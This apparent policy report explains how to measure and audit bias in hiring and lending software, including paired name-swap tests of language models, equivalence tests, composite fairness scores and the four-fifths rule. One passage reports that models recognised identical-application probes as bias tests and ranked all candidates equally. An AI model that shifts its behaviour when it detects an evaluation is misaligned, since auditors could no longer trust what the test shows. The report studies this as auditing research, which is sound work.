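Statisticians can reduce some of the error. *ℓBISG* (2026) recommends keeping the probabilities instead of assigning everyone to their most likely group, which can avoid bias in the estimated gap. A correction called BIRDiE can reduce the error further, but it assumes that surnames have no separate effect on the outcome once race, location and other recorded factors are known. That assumption would be risky for a résumé screener that reads names. BISG also needs detailed tables of surnames and neighbourhoods by race, which few countries have,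 and no comparable method would reveal most disabilities.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on inferred race in its 2013 case against the car lender Ally Bank and in several later cases, and critics questioned whether guesses could support heavy penalties. The criticism is fair when a regulator compares a gap with a precise tolerance, because the error from inferring race can exceed the margin by which a system passes or fails. Inferred race is more useful for deciding which systems to investigate. A company could also ask a sample of applicants about their race and use the answers to estimate the error in the inferred gap.

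### Computing on encrypted answers

Encryption makes it possible to use applicants' own answers without showing them to the employer. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, designed with InfoJobs, a large European job platform. The system uses multi-party computation, which lets two organisations calculate a joint result without revealing their data to each other.

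1. After learning the result of an application, the candidate can go to a page run by an independent third party, such as a research centre, and choose whether to state their ethnicity or another characteristic.
2. The third party turns the answer into a number, say 2 for group B, and splits it using a random number such as 731. The employer receives 733, the third party keeps −731, and the original answer is deleted. Neither number reveals anything by itself.
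3. Candidates who decline get a dummy value, which the software splits the same way, so the employer can't tell who answered.
4. The two organisations run a joint calculation that adds the shares together in encrypted form and outputs only group totals, such as selection rates.

The third party also helps with consent, because candidates who decline aren't refusing the company that is judging them. He and colleagues note that the law does not yet specify who may act as this third party. The privacy guarantee fails if the two organisations secretly combine their shares.

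InfoJobs ran the calculation on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates in about 46 minutes, which shows that the calculation is practical at scale. But the trial used only age and sex, which candidates had already given to the platform, and InfoJobs simulated the third party itself. Nobody yet knows how many applicants would disclose their ethnicity or disability to a real third party.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Asking after the decision removes pressure on applicants, but rejected applicants may be less willing to answer. Suppose that, in both groups of the worked example, 60% of selected applicants answer and 30% of rejected applicants do. The measured selection rates would be 67% and 55%, and the impact ratio would be 0.83 instead of 0.76. The employer knows the overall selection rate, so it could notice that selected applicants are overrepresented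 among those who answered, but correcting the gap would require assumptions about who didn't answer in each group.

### Paired tests of language models

A paired test requires no data about real applicants. The tester submits two applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compares the responses. Economists developed the method to study human employers. In one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the employer contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The method suits language models well because a tester can send them thousands of applications in a day without wasting recruiters' time.

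*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested whether fourteen models would advance a candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, recommended advancing candidates with White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-coded names. Later models showed either no detectable gap or a gap in favour of Black-coded names, the largest being 3.01 points in a small Llama model.

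Only pairs in which the two candidates received different answers help show a gap, and most pairs received the same answer twice. GPT-3.5-turbo chose only the White-coded candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-coded one in 443. Chance alone would split these 1,396 pairs about evenly, and McNemar's test checks whether it could plausibly produce the observed split. The test statistic is (|953 − 443| − 1)² / 1,396, or about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Since each job posting supplied four pairs, the researchers also checked that the result held when they treated postings, not pairs, as the independent observations.

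A September 2026 test of five current models found even less. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 names and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after correction for multiple testing. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the Black–White gap was −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.2.

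A finding of no gap means little unless the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. The test measured a large gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. More requests would not fully solve this, because 12 profiles and 40 names cover only a small part of the variety in real applications.

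The design of the test can matter as much as the candidate's name:

- **Order.** Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions in the rankings, at least as much as the measured effect of any demographic signal. A tester has to rotate the order.
- **Recognition.** When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models afterwards what identical applications under different names had been for, they usually answered that it was a fairness or bias test. The models also ranked all such candidates equally, so this format revealed no preferences. Applications of varying quality concealed the test much better.
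- **The signal.** *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals for the same group changed both the size and the direction of the measured bias.
- **The question.** The later models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* mostly favoured women when choosing whom to interview. But a model may favour women for interviews and still suggest lower pay for them.

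*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found such a pay gap. The researchers produced 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The male versions received estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher on average, with a gap in every model, whether it was assigned the role of a recruiter or a senior HR expert. However, the versions also differed in wording. For example, men were described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic". A smaller experiment separated the effect of these descriptions from that of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

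The evidence on prompt wording is mixed. Vohra and Ravikiran rephrased their instructions and found no effect. Differences between the applications of Black-named and White-named candidates in the subsample explained why the gap had first seemed to reverse. However, Keita and colleagues cite a study in which simple anti-bias instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic context, and interview rates then favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 points. A regulator should therefore ask for tests with the employer's actual prompt and variations on it.

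Testers also have to repeat identical requests because a language model can answer the same question differently, even at the setting meant to prevent this. If a model approved a borderline résumé half the time at random, two identical copies would get different answers in half of all pairs. A tester who tried only one pair, with a different name on each copy, could mistake this for discrimination. Repeatedly sending the same résumé under the same name shows how often answers differ by chance.

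A paired test detects only whether the software reacts to the signal, so the tool in the worked example would pass despite its impact ratio of 0.76. People who reject liability for unequal outcomes may see this as an advantage, since a paired test comes close to measuring unequal treatment itself. Those who want to regulate outcomes also need data on real applicants and on the final decisions, because recruiters may override the software. For this reason, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls tests of a model by itself only a preliminary look at bias.

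### When a gap could be chance

Suppose an employer has used a tool on only 50 people from each group and selected 25 from A and 19 from B. The impact ratio is 0.76, as in the worked example, but a few borderline decisions could have changed it. A significance test starts from the presumption that there is no gap and asks how surprising the data would then be. It divides the gap by its standard error, the typical size of a gap produced by chance:

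z = gap / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the overall selection rate, 44%, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The standard error is about 9.9 points, so z is 12/9.9, or about 1.2. This gap is not significant, because z is below the conventional threshold of 1.96. Chance alone would produce a gap beyond that threshold, in either direction, in about 1 in 20 tests.

Now suppose a large platform selects 50% of 10,000 people in one group and 48% of 10,000 in the other. The impact ratio is 0.96, well above 0.8, but z is about 2.8, so the gap is statistically significant. An auditor would flag only the small employer if they used the impact ratio alone, and only the large platform if they used significance alone. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises the common practice of comparing a single estimate with the four-fifths rule because it ignores this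 uncertainty and treats large and small groups alike.

The small employer's result doesn't show that its tool is fair. If the true selection rates were 50% and 38%, a test with 50 people per group would detect the gap only about 22% of the time. This chance of detection is called the power of the test. Raising it to the usual target of 80% would take about 270 people per group.

Audits of pricing software need different formulas for uncertainty because the software charges the same customer profile the same price every time. Standard formulas treat whatever the auditor's model can't explain as random noise, but here it reflects parts of the pricing rule that the model fails to capture. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) shows how this affects a common test for proxies, which estimates how strongly a factor such as location affects the price, first without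 race in the calculation and then with it. If the estimate changes, the factor was partly standing in for race. The usual formula overstates the uncertainty in that change because it treats the two estimates as independent, although they come from the same prices and tend to move together.

Huang and Hooker reanalysed quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula flagged no insurer for using proxies. The corrected formula showed a statistically significant change for all 34, and for 16 of them the change also met Huang and Hooker's 10% threshold for practical importance. Premiums in mostly non-white ZIP codes were $34 to $158 a year higher than in comparable white ones. The insurance industry disputes how the data measure risk, so Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of the method, not as a judgment of any insurer.

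### Making the provider show that the gap is small

A significance test gives companies a poor incentive, because the less data they collect, the less likely the test is to detect a gap. With enough data, the test will flag even a trivial gap.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is too large, and the company has to show that it is smaller than the tolerance. The draft European standard on bias starts from the same assumption. The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval, a range of plausible values for the true gap, and checks whether all of it lies within the tolerance. Drug regulators have long used this kind of test to check that a generic medicine works like the original.

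Huang and Hooker recommend three possible verdicts. A system passes if the whole interval is within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval is outside it. If the interval crosses the limit, the verdict is "insufficient information", and the company must collect more data or follow a procedure agreed in advance. With a tolerance of 5 points, the verdicts would be:

| Selected in each group | Measured gap | z | Significance test | 90% interval | Equivalence test |
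|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 and 19 of 50 | 12 points | 1.2 | No significant gap | −4 to 28 | Insufficient information |
| 500 of 1,000 and 380 of 1,000 | 12 points | 5.4 | Significant gap | 8 to 16 | Fail |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,800 of 10,000 | 2 points | 2.8 | Significant gap | 1 to 3 | Pass |
| 100 of 200 in both | 0 | 0 | No significant gap | −8 to 8 | Insufficient information |
| 500 of 1,000 in both | 0 | 0 | No significant gap | −4 to 4 | Pass |

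With 200 people per group and selection rates near 50%, no tool can pass, even if its measured gap is exactly zero. With 1,000 per group, a tool passes only if the measured gap is below about 1.3 points, and a perfectly fair tool would miss that mark by chance more than half the time. The sample a company needs depends on how far its true gap is below the tolerance:

n per group ≈ 2p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 0.84)² / (tolerance − true gap)²

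The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of passing a tool whose gap equals the tolerance and an 80% chance of passing one whose gap is below it. The employer needs about 3,400 people per group if the true gap is 2 points, and about 31,000 per group if it is 4 points.

Many employers will never have enough applicants to measure a gap reliably. They could combine several years of data, although the tool may change during that time. A vendor could also combine data from several customers, but pooling can hide large gaps in individual jobs. A regulator could set a wider tolerance for small samples or accept a paired test as partial evidence.

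The choice of test also depends on the consequences of failing it. Employers can fairly object to being penalized only because they lacked the data to rule out a disparity. In a lawsuit, the claimant normally has to show the disparity, so a significance test is more natural. But a provider that wants to sell a high-risk system in the EU already has to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements, so an equivalence test fits better.

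Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, suggest two tests built around a tolerance. The formal test, used for official findings, limits the risk of wrongly declaring a violation, while the screening test limits the risk of missing one. A regulator could use the screening test to decide which systems to investigate and reserve penalties for gaps that the formal test identifies as violations.

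### Small and intersecting groups

The financial firms that Chhun and colleagues consulted looked almost exclusively at one characteristic at a time, which can miss a tool that disadvantages only older women, for example. Since these firms hold data on only a few such characteristics, Chhun and colleagues think most of the firms could study combinations of two or three.

Some of these groups will still be small. If 60 of the 1,000 applicants from group B were women over 55 and the tool selected 38% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about ±12 percentage points. Some practitioners require at least 30 people per group, but Chhun and colleagues warn that 30 may not be enough, because the size needed also depends on the gap the auditor wants to detect. They recommend setting the minimum case by case and merging groups or redrawing age bands when groups fall below it.

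Merging small categories can hide the people the analysis was meant to protect. Leaving those categories out, as New York City's audit rule permits, can do the same. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a Bayesian method that combines the few observations from a very small group with an explicit starting assumption. With so little data, the result can depend heavily on that assumption, so a regulator would probably want to specify it.

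Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a perfectly fair tool undergoes 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant gap is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each gap must meet a 0.25% level. When *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applied this correction to its fourteen models, two of the nine significant gaps in favour of Black-coded names were no longer significant. The correction also makes real gaps harder to find, particularly in small groups. A less strict alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags.

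Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. If a system has to pass for every group, adding groups makes a fair tool more likely to fail without making a biased one more likely to pass. A fair tool with an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests would pass them all only about 1% of the time. A regulator that uses equivalence tests should therefore name a few groups for which a tool must pass and use the remaining combinations for screening.

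Chhun and colleagues recommend that every fairness analysis in a financial firm include three items:

1. A confidence interval for each metric, with the method used to calculate it.
2. For models trained in-house, how much the measured gap varies when the firm trains the model again with different random starting values. Two training runs on the same data can produce different gaps, so a firm that reports only one could choose the most flattering.
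3. For each group without a significant gap, the smallest gap the test could have detected.

If the employer with 50 applicants per group reported no significant gap, the third item would require it to add that its test could reliably detect only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more. Where a firm has inferred people's race or relied on people to volunteer it, a regulator should also ask how many people's group is unknown and how much plausible errors could change the result.

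## What makes a metric interpretable and adjustable enough for compliance?

Most of the people who act on a fairness metric, such as compliance officers, regulators and judges, are not statisticians. A metric is interpretable for them if they can explain the number in terms of what happens to people, trace it to a stage of the decision and compare it across systems, and if an outsider can check it.

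"Adjustable" can mean that a regulator can set a metric's parameters, such as the tolerance, or that the owner of a system can correct the system when it fails.

### Five ways to express a gap

In the worked example, the selection rates of 50% and 38% differ by 12 percentage points and give an impact ratio of 0.76. A third measure, the odds ratio, compares the two groups' odds of selection, which are selections divided by rejections. Group A has 500 of each, so its odds are 1. Group B has 380 selections and 620 rejections, so its odds are 0.61 and the odds ratio is also 0.61.

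A standardised mean difference describes scores before anyone applies a cut-off. It is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Suppose the scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and group B's average is 0.31 standard deviations lower. The other measures then depend on where the employer sets the cut-off:

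| Cut-off | Selected from A | Selected from B | Difference | Impact ratio | Odds ratio | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 91% | 4 points | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Middle | 50% | 38% | 12 points | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| High | 5% | 2.6% | 2.4 points | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The difference is the easiest to explain, since it means that 12 fewer of every 100 applicants get through from group B than from group A. But it looks harmless at the high cut-off, where an applicant from group B has half the chance of one from group A. The ratio makes that disparity clear, but at the low cut-off it is close to 1, although the tool rejects applicants from group B 1.8 times as often. Chhun and colleagues make the same point about consumer credit, where lenders approve about 95% of applications and a 20% gap between groups would be very unlikely. A regulator of such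 a market would do better to compare refusal rates.

The odds ratio treats selection and rejection symmetrically and varies less with the cut-off, which helps in comparing systems. But it is easy to misinterpret, because many readers will take 0.61 to mean that group B is 61% as likely to be selected, when the correct figure is 76%. The standardised mean difference doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a vendor could report it before any customer has chosen one. But it is measured in standard deviations, which don't correspond to an outcome people experience, and an outsider can't check it without the scores.

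The fifth option, a composite index, combines several metrics into one number. It does worst on most of these tests, as the Indian example below shows.

A standard can use more than one measure of the gap between groups. If a company publishes how many people it selected and rejected in each group, anyone can calculate the difference between the selection rates, their ratio and the odds ratio. But a reader who has only a ratio, such as 0.76, can't calculate how many people were affected.

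### Tracing a gap to a stage of hiring

A single selection rate can't reveal where in the process a gap arose. He and colleagues, who tested encrypted monitoring with the job platform InfoJobs, use different metrics for different stages:

- **Who applies.** Pool diversity is each group's share of the candidates. If an advertising algorithm hides a vacancy from women, the problem appears here, even if the employer later selects men and women at equal rates.
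- **How the software ranks them.** One metric compares a group's share of the top positions with its share of the pool. If women are half of the applicants and 8 of the top 20, the result is −10 points. Where the order also matters, another version gives each place a weight, for instance 1 for first place and 0.5 for third.
- **What the employer decides.** Demographic parity and equal opportunity apply here, because they compare who actually gets an interview or a job.

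Results for many jobs also need to be combined, and the reported gap can depend on the method. Suppose one job with 9,000 applicants has no gap, and four jobs with 250 applicants each have gaps of 20 points. The average gap is 2 points if weighted by applicants, but 16 if each job counts equally. He et al. recommend reporting both. Gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out. If one job has a 10-point gap against women and another of the same size has a 10-point gap against men, both averages are zero. Counting the jobs with gaps outside the tolerance in either direction would avoid this problem.

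### What users could read from a fairness dashboard

InfoJobs built these metrics into a dashboard that covers single vacancies, job titles, companies and the whole platform, and tracks changes over time. The work took a data scientist about five months, with help from colleagues. He and his colleagues report that calculating the metrics was easier than making sure that developers, product teams, sales teams and clients read the results correctly.

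The simplest displays compare a share with a benchmark. In one example, women are 39.4% of the applicants for a vacancy, compared with 35.1% for similar job titles and 43.3% across the platform. A recruiter can see that the vacancy attracts a higher share of women than similar ones do, but a client who looks only at the platform average could conclude that something is wrong.

Users found the dashboard harder to interpret once it combined several metrics, groups and levels, especially for intersecting groups such as older women. They needed guidance on how many candidates a vacancy must have before its figures are meaningful. The project also couldn't settle on tolerances that suited every context, so it could not immediately use the dashboard to send automatic alerts. This evidence comes from one platform and was reported by a team that included its staff. The team did not report testing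 how many users drew the right conclusion, which could be done easily by showing users a few results and asking what happened to whom.

The equal opportunity metric requires knowing who is qualified, and nobody can label every candidate by hand on a platform with millions of applications. The industry partners therefore expected to rely on algorithmic matching scores, which may be biased. If a platform uses the same score to define who is qualified and to select candidates, it is evaluating the tool against the tool's own output, and a reader of the dashboard would have no way to notice.

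### What a composite score hides

India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), a technical body within the Department of Telecommunications, issued a standard for rating the fairness of AI systems on 7 July 2023, according to OpenGov Asia. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, describe its three steps:

1. A questionnaire rates the risk of bias as high, medium or low.
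2. The assessor chooses fairness metrics and tolerances that suit the use.
3. The assessor tests the system and combines the results into a Bias Index for each protected attribute and one Fairness Score for the system.

The standard focuses on data in tables and models trained with known outcomes, so it would suit a tool that scores game results better than it would suit a language model that reads résumés.

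The two formulas come from Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*:

Bias Index = √(average of (metric − ideal value)²)

Fairness Score = 1 − √(average of (Bias Index)²)

The ideal value of a fairness metric is 0 if it measures a difference between groups and 1 if it measures a ratio. The 2022 paper suggests calling a system fair if it scores at least 0.9. It argues for a single score because different users choose different metrics and many organisations buying AI can't test it themselves. A small employer could use a certificate more easily than a table of error rates.

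The paper uses five metrics: the difference and the ratio in favourable outcomes, the gaps in true and false positive rates, and the average of those two gaps. In the worked example, their values are −0.12, 0.76, 0, 0 and 0. The Bias Index is 0.12 and the Fairness Score is 0.88, so the tool narrowly fails. If the assessor leaves out the ratio, which repeats the difference in another form, the score rises to 0.94. If the assessor keeps the ratio but adds a second attribute, such as age, on which the tool shows no gaps, the score is 0.92. Either change makes the tool pass, even though it selects no more people from group B.

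Something similar happened in the paper's own experiment with German credit data. The researchers balanced the training data by sex and trained the model again. The gap in true positive rates grew from 7 to 9 points and the gap in false positive rates from 13 to 17, yet the Fairness Score rose from 0.896 to 0.914, just enough to pass. There were two reasons:

- The paper calculates the first two metrics on the training data, not on the model's decisions. Balancing the data made both of them perfect.
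- After balancing, the two error gaps pointed in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out in the fifth metric.

The test set had only about 150 people, so chance may explain some of the change in error rates. The paper's procedure also checks each metric against a band of ±0.1, which would catch the 17-point gap, but a buyer who saw only the score would not learn of the gap.

The score can also indicate bias where there is little. An insurance dataset scored 0.888, outside the "fair" range, although the paper concludes that the dataset shows no significant bias. About 14% of men and 10% of women in the data had the favourable outcome. The difference is small, but the ratio of the two rates, 0.75, lowered the score.

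*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents software that implements the standard. Its formula measures a model's distance from a "fair" baseline model instead of from the ideal values. In the paper's results on the COMPAS data, the baseline has a gap of 0.19 in favourable outcomes, while the model labelled racially biased has a gap of 0.11. Using the formula and the five reported metrics, the model labelled racially biased would get a Bias Index of about 0.20, while a model with no gaps would get 0.38, which is worse.

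BSA (2023), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Workday, objected to the scoring in its submission on the draft standard. It argued that prescribed scores would add cost and complexity, and that regulators should instead list the factors companies ought to consider. It also opposed outside audits because auditors had no agreed criteria or professional body. BSA is right that the suitable metric depends on the use, but the standard already leaves that choice open, and that choice makes the score easy to manipulate. Giving companies only a list of factors would make their results even harder to compare.

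Officials who want a single number could report the worst result instead of an average. They would divide each gap by its tolerance and publish the largest ratio. For the balanced German model, that ratio would be 1.7, because its worst gap is 17 points and the tolerance is 10. A reader could then ask which gap produced that ratio and whom it affected.

### Settings that a regulator can fix

Once a regulator has chosen a metric, it has four settings to decide.

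The regulator can set different tolerances for different uses without changing the formula. He et al. let users set the tolerance but require them to document their reasons, and they treat a breach as a warning, not as a finding of discrimination.

Whether a tool passes can depend on which comparison group the rule uses. If a tool selects 50%, 46% and 38% of three equally large groups, the lowest group's selection rate is 0.76 times the highest group's, 0.79 times the combined rate of the other two groups and 0.85 times the rate for all applicants. If the ratio must be at least 0.8, the tool fails the first two comparisons and passes the third. Comparing with the highest group is the strictest rule, but it needs a minimum group size. Otherwise, a group of five people who all happen to be selected could become the benchmark for every other group.

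The regulator needs to set the list of permitted explanatory factors itself, because some factors are more contentious than others. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of refusing blind applicants a driving test, which almost everyone accepts. Counting years of continuous employment would be more contentious, because it may disadvantage women who took time off to raise children.

A fairness metric can combine the gaps between groups in two kinds of error, with a weight on each. The weights are a moral judgement, and writing them down lets people dispute it. Suppose an agency is choosing between two fraud detectors. The first has a 2-point gap between groups in the share of honest claimants it flags and an 8-point gap in the share of fraud it misses. The second has gaps of 5 and 3 points. With equal weights, the second is better, averaging 4 points against 5. If the regulator decides that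 a gap in false accusations matters three times as much, the first is better, averaging 3.5 points against 4.5.

### Correcting a system that fails

Chhun and colleagues divide the methods for correcting a model into three groups, according to when they apply.

**Before training**, a company can correct labels, add missing people or change how much each record counts. In the worked example, 40% of all applicants are qualified, but only 30% of group B. Counting each qualified person in group B as 1.33 people and each unqualified person as 0.86 would raise the group's weighted share of qualified people to 40%. For group A, weights of 0.8 for qualified people and 1.2 for unqualified people would also produce a 40% share. The company can use the corrected data to train several models. But if the original records were accurate, the models would learn a false qualification rate for each group,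 and if managers' ratings were unfair, correcting the ratings would be a better remedy.

**During training**, a company can change what the model optimises. An ordinary model minimises its prediction error. A corrected one might minimise:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

When λ is zero, the gap has no effect on training. Raising λ narrows the gap but lowers accuracy. This method may offer the best balance between accuracy and a smaller gap, but it requires access to the training process.

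After training, a company can adjust the scores or set a different cut-off for each group. Both methods need only the scores, so they work even on a model bought from a vendor that reveals nothing else.

Group-specific cut-offs are the simplest correction and the most open to legal challenge. If the cut-off is 0.50 for group A and 0.45 for group B, an applicant from group A who scores 0.47 is rejected only because of their group. American employers may not do this, and in Europe it looks like direct discrimination. EU law allows some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men. Automatically preferring people with lower scores would be even harder to defend.

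Supporters can reply that equal scores don't always mean equal ability. In the earlier example of label bias, the tool underrates capable people in group B, so a single cut-off treats equally capable people differently. That is a strong argument for correcting the score but a weaker one for a lower cut-off, which would also admit people in group B whom the managers had rated correctly.

The legal problem also affects the choice of metric. Chhun and colleagues point out that where risk differs between groups, equalising error rates generally leads to a separate cut-off for each group. A regulator who demands equal error rates should therefore check that companies have a lawful way to achieve them. This is hardest for employers who buy their software, because they often can't change the data or the training and may have to ask the vendor for a different model or stop using the tool.

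Correcting data for one attribute can also change the bias for another. In the 2022 Indian paper, balancing American income data by sex raised the Bias Index for race slightly, from 0.19 to 0.20. Balancing the same data by marital status cut the index for sex from 0.31 to 0.07, probably because far more of the men in the data were married. A company therefore has to test every protected attribute again after any correction.

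### Fairness hacking

Every setting left open also lets whoever runs the test choose the most flattering result. Kristof Meding and Thilo Hagendorff call this fairness hacking, and they distinguish switching metrics until one looks good from keeping the same metric but changing which attributes the test includes. The 2022 Indian paper acknowledges that its own framework has a related weakness, because whoever decides which groups count as privileged can manipulate the result.

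A company choosing among four metrics, three comparison groups and three time periods can produce 36 versions of the same audit. If a biased tool had an independent 10% chance of passing each version, it would have a 98% chance of passing at least one. Real versions overlap, so the true chance is lower, but a company that reports only its best result still has a large advantage.

The choice of sample can matter even more. Suppose the employer in the worked example also uses the tool for easy-to-fill jobs, with 4,000 applicants from each group and a selection rate of 90% in both. Including these applicants raises the overall selection rates to 82% and 79.6% and the impact ratio from 0.76 to 0.97, so the employer could report the higher ratio using only correct figures.

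The remedy is to make these choices before anyone sees the results, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. The European draft's bias profile already requires a provider to set its tolerances before testing. The Indian procedure of 2022 also sets the tolerance band first, but it lets the assessor substitute "any other metric considered appropriate", so the more important choice, the metric, is not settled in advance. A full test plan would specify the decision and stage under test, the applicants and dates, the groups, the four settings above, the minimum sample size and the treatment of missing data.

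Filing a test plan in advance doesn't help if the company has already tried every option in private. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the test to use data that don't exist yet, such as the next six months of applications, or data that only the auditor holds. It could also require companies to disclose every test they ran.

A metric fixed in advance may turn out to miss the real problem, so companies should remain free to add analyses later, as long as they label them as additions and still publish the planned result. Developers may also tune a model to the one metric they know the regulator will check. It would be harder to do that if an auditor added a second metric without announcing it, but a company could fairly object to being penalized for failing a test it could not prepare for. The unannounced metric is better used to decide which systems need a closer look.

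## Where have regulators already attached numbers to bias?

American authorities have written formulas for measuring bias into at least four documents: federal hiring guidelines from 1978, a New York City rule on hiring software, a draft Colorado rule for life insurers, and a court settlement with Meta over housing advertisements. All but the New York rule set a limit on acceptable disparity, and only the settlement required a company to meet it.

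### The four-fifths rule

The oldest of these numbers is 80%. Under the Uniform Guidelines, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. Adverse impact is the Guidelines' term for a disparity that the employer has to justify.

The 80% figure came from California, where the state's fair employment commission assembled a panel of advisers on testing in 1971. According to one member's later account, some wanted a limit of 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. Many would have preferred a significance test, but the commission's staff had to apply the rule themselves, and they could work out a ratio by hand. Four federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978.

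The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines describes the four-fifths rule as a practical way to keep the agencies' attention on serious gaps, and expressly not as a legal definition. In one example, an employer hires 3 of 20 male applicants and 1 of 10 female applicants. The women's hiring rate is 0.67 of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold, but hiring one more woman would have put the women's rate ahead, so the agencies would draw no conclusion. A gap too small to breach the threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

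The exception for small numbers matters because chance alone can push a fair tool's impact ratio below 0.8. If such a tool selects 10% of applicants on average and an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, this would happen more than half the time.

An employer who fails the test has to show that the selection procedure is job-related or change it. Under the Guidelines, the agencies normally look at the final result of a hiring process before they examine its separate stages, but claimants don't have to. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than white candidates, but the Supreme Court ruled that this did not excuse the written test. An employer whose recruiters use interviews to correct for a biased screening tool could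 lose for the same reason.

### Two standard deviations

Courts mostly rely on a different test, which also began as a rule of thumb. *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977) concerned grand juries in a Texas county where 79.1% of the population was Mexican-American. Over 11 years, officials summoned 870 people, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. Random selection would have produced about 688. The standard deviation of that count, meaning its typical variation by chance, is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was 29 standard deviations. The Supreme Court remarked in a footnote that, in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. Two standard deviations is close to the 1.96 used in ordinary significance tests.

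The Court applied the idea to hiring later that year in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*. A suburban school district near St. Louis had hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. If the relevant labour market included the city, where many more teachers were Black, the expected share was 15.4% and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, the expected share was 5.7% and the shortfall was fewer than two. The statistics did not show which market was right, and the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide.

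In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), four justices wrote that courts had used the four-fifths rule only as a rule of thumb, and that the Court had never treated any particular number of standard deviations as decisive. The two tests can lead to different conclusions. Boston's police department tested officers' hair for cocaine, and over 99% of white officers and over 98% of Black officers passed. The impact ratio was about 0.99, far above four-fifths, yet in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) a federal appeals court held that the gap was statistically significant and enough for the first step of a disparate impact case, though the city could still try to justify the test.

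*The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004) describes the older rule as intuitively appealing and easy to calculate, but identifies many ambiguities in how it is defined and used.

### How the rule spread into software

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, object to what computer scientists did with the rule. Researchers turned it into a metric, named the metric "disparate impact" after the whole legal doctrine, and built it into popular fairness toolkits. By their definition, a dataset has disparate impact if:

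P(selected | minority) / P(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8

A court would also ask which population to compare, whether a particular practice caused the gap, and whether the employer had a good reason for that practice. Watkins and colleagues point out that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that regulators with limited resources use the rule only for employment. A developer who applies it to loans or exam results is using it outside the one setting it was written for.

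The software version also compares different groups. The federal rule compares each group with the one that has the highest selection rate, whereas the software version compares all minority groups combined with the majority. Suppose a tool selects 40% of 600 applicants from the largest group, 60% of 200 from a second group and 36% of 200 from a third. Under the federal rule, the third group's ratio is 0.36/0.60, or 0.60, which is a clear warning. The software version combines the second and third groups, which gives a selection rate of 48% and a ratio of 0.48/0.40, or 1.2. A developer who looked only at that ratio would not see that the third group was doing badly.

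Part of this complaint is about vocabulary, and a developer who treats the ratio as a reason to look closer does little harm with it. The danger is a company mistaking 0.81 on a dashboard for legal clearance. The EEOC's guidance *Title VII and AI* (2023) applied the four-fifths rule to hiring software but warned employers that passing it might not be enough to show that a tool was lawful. The agency took the guidance off its website in January 2025. The rule itself remains in place for private employers until the EEOC completes its plan to rescind the Guidelines.

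### New York City requires the ratio and sets no limit

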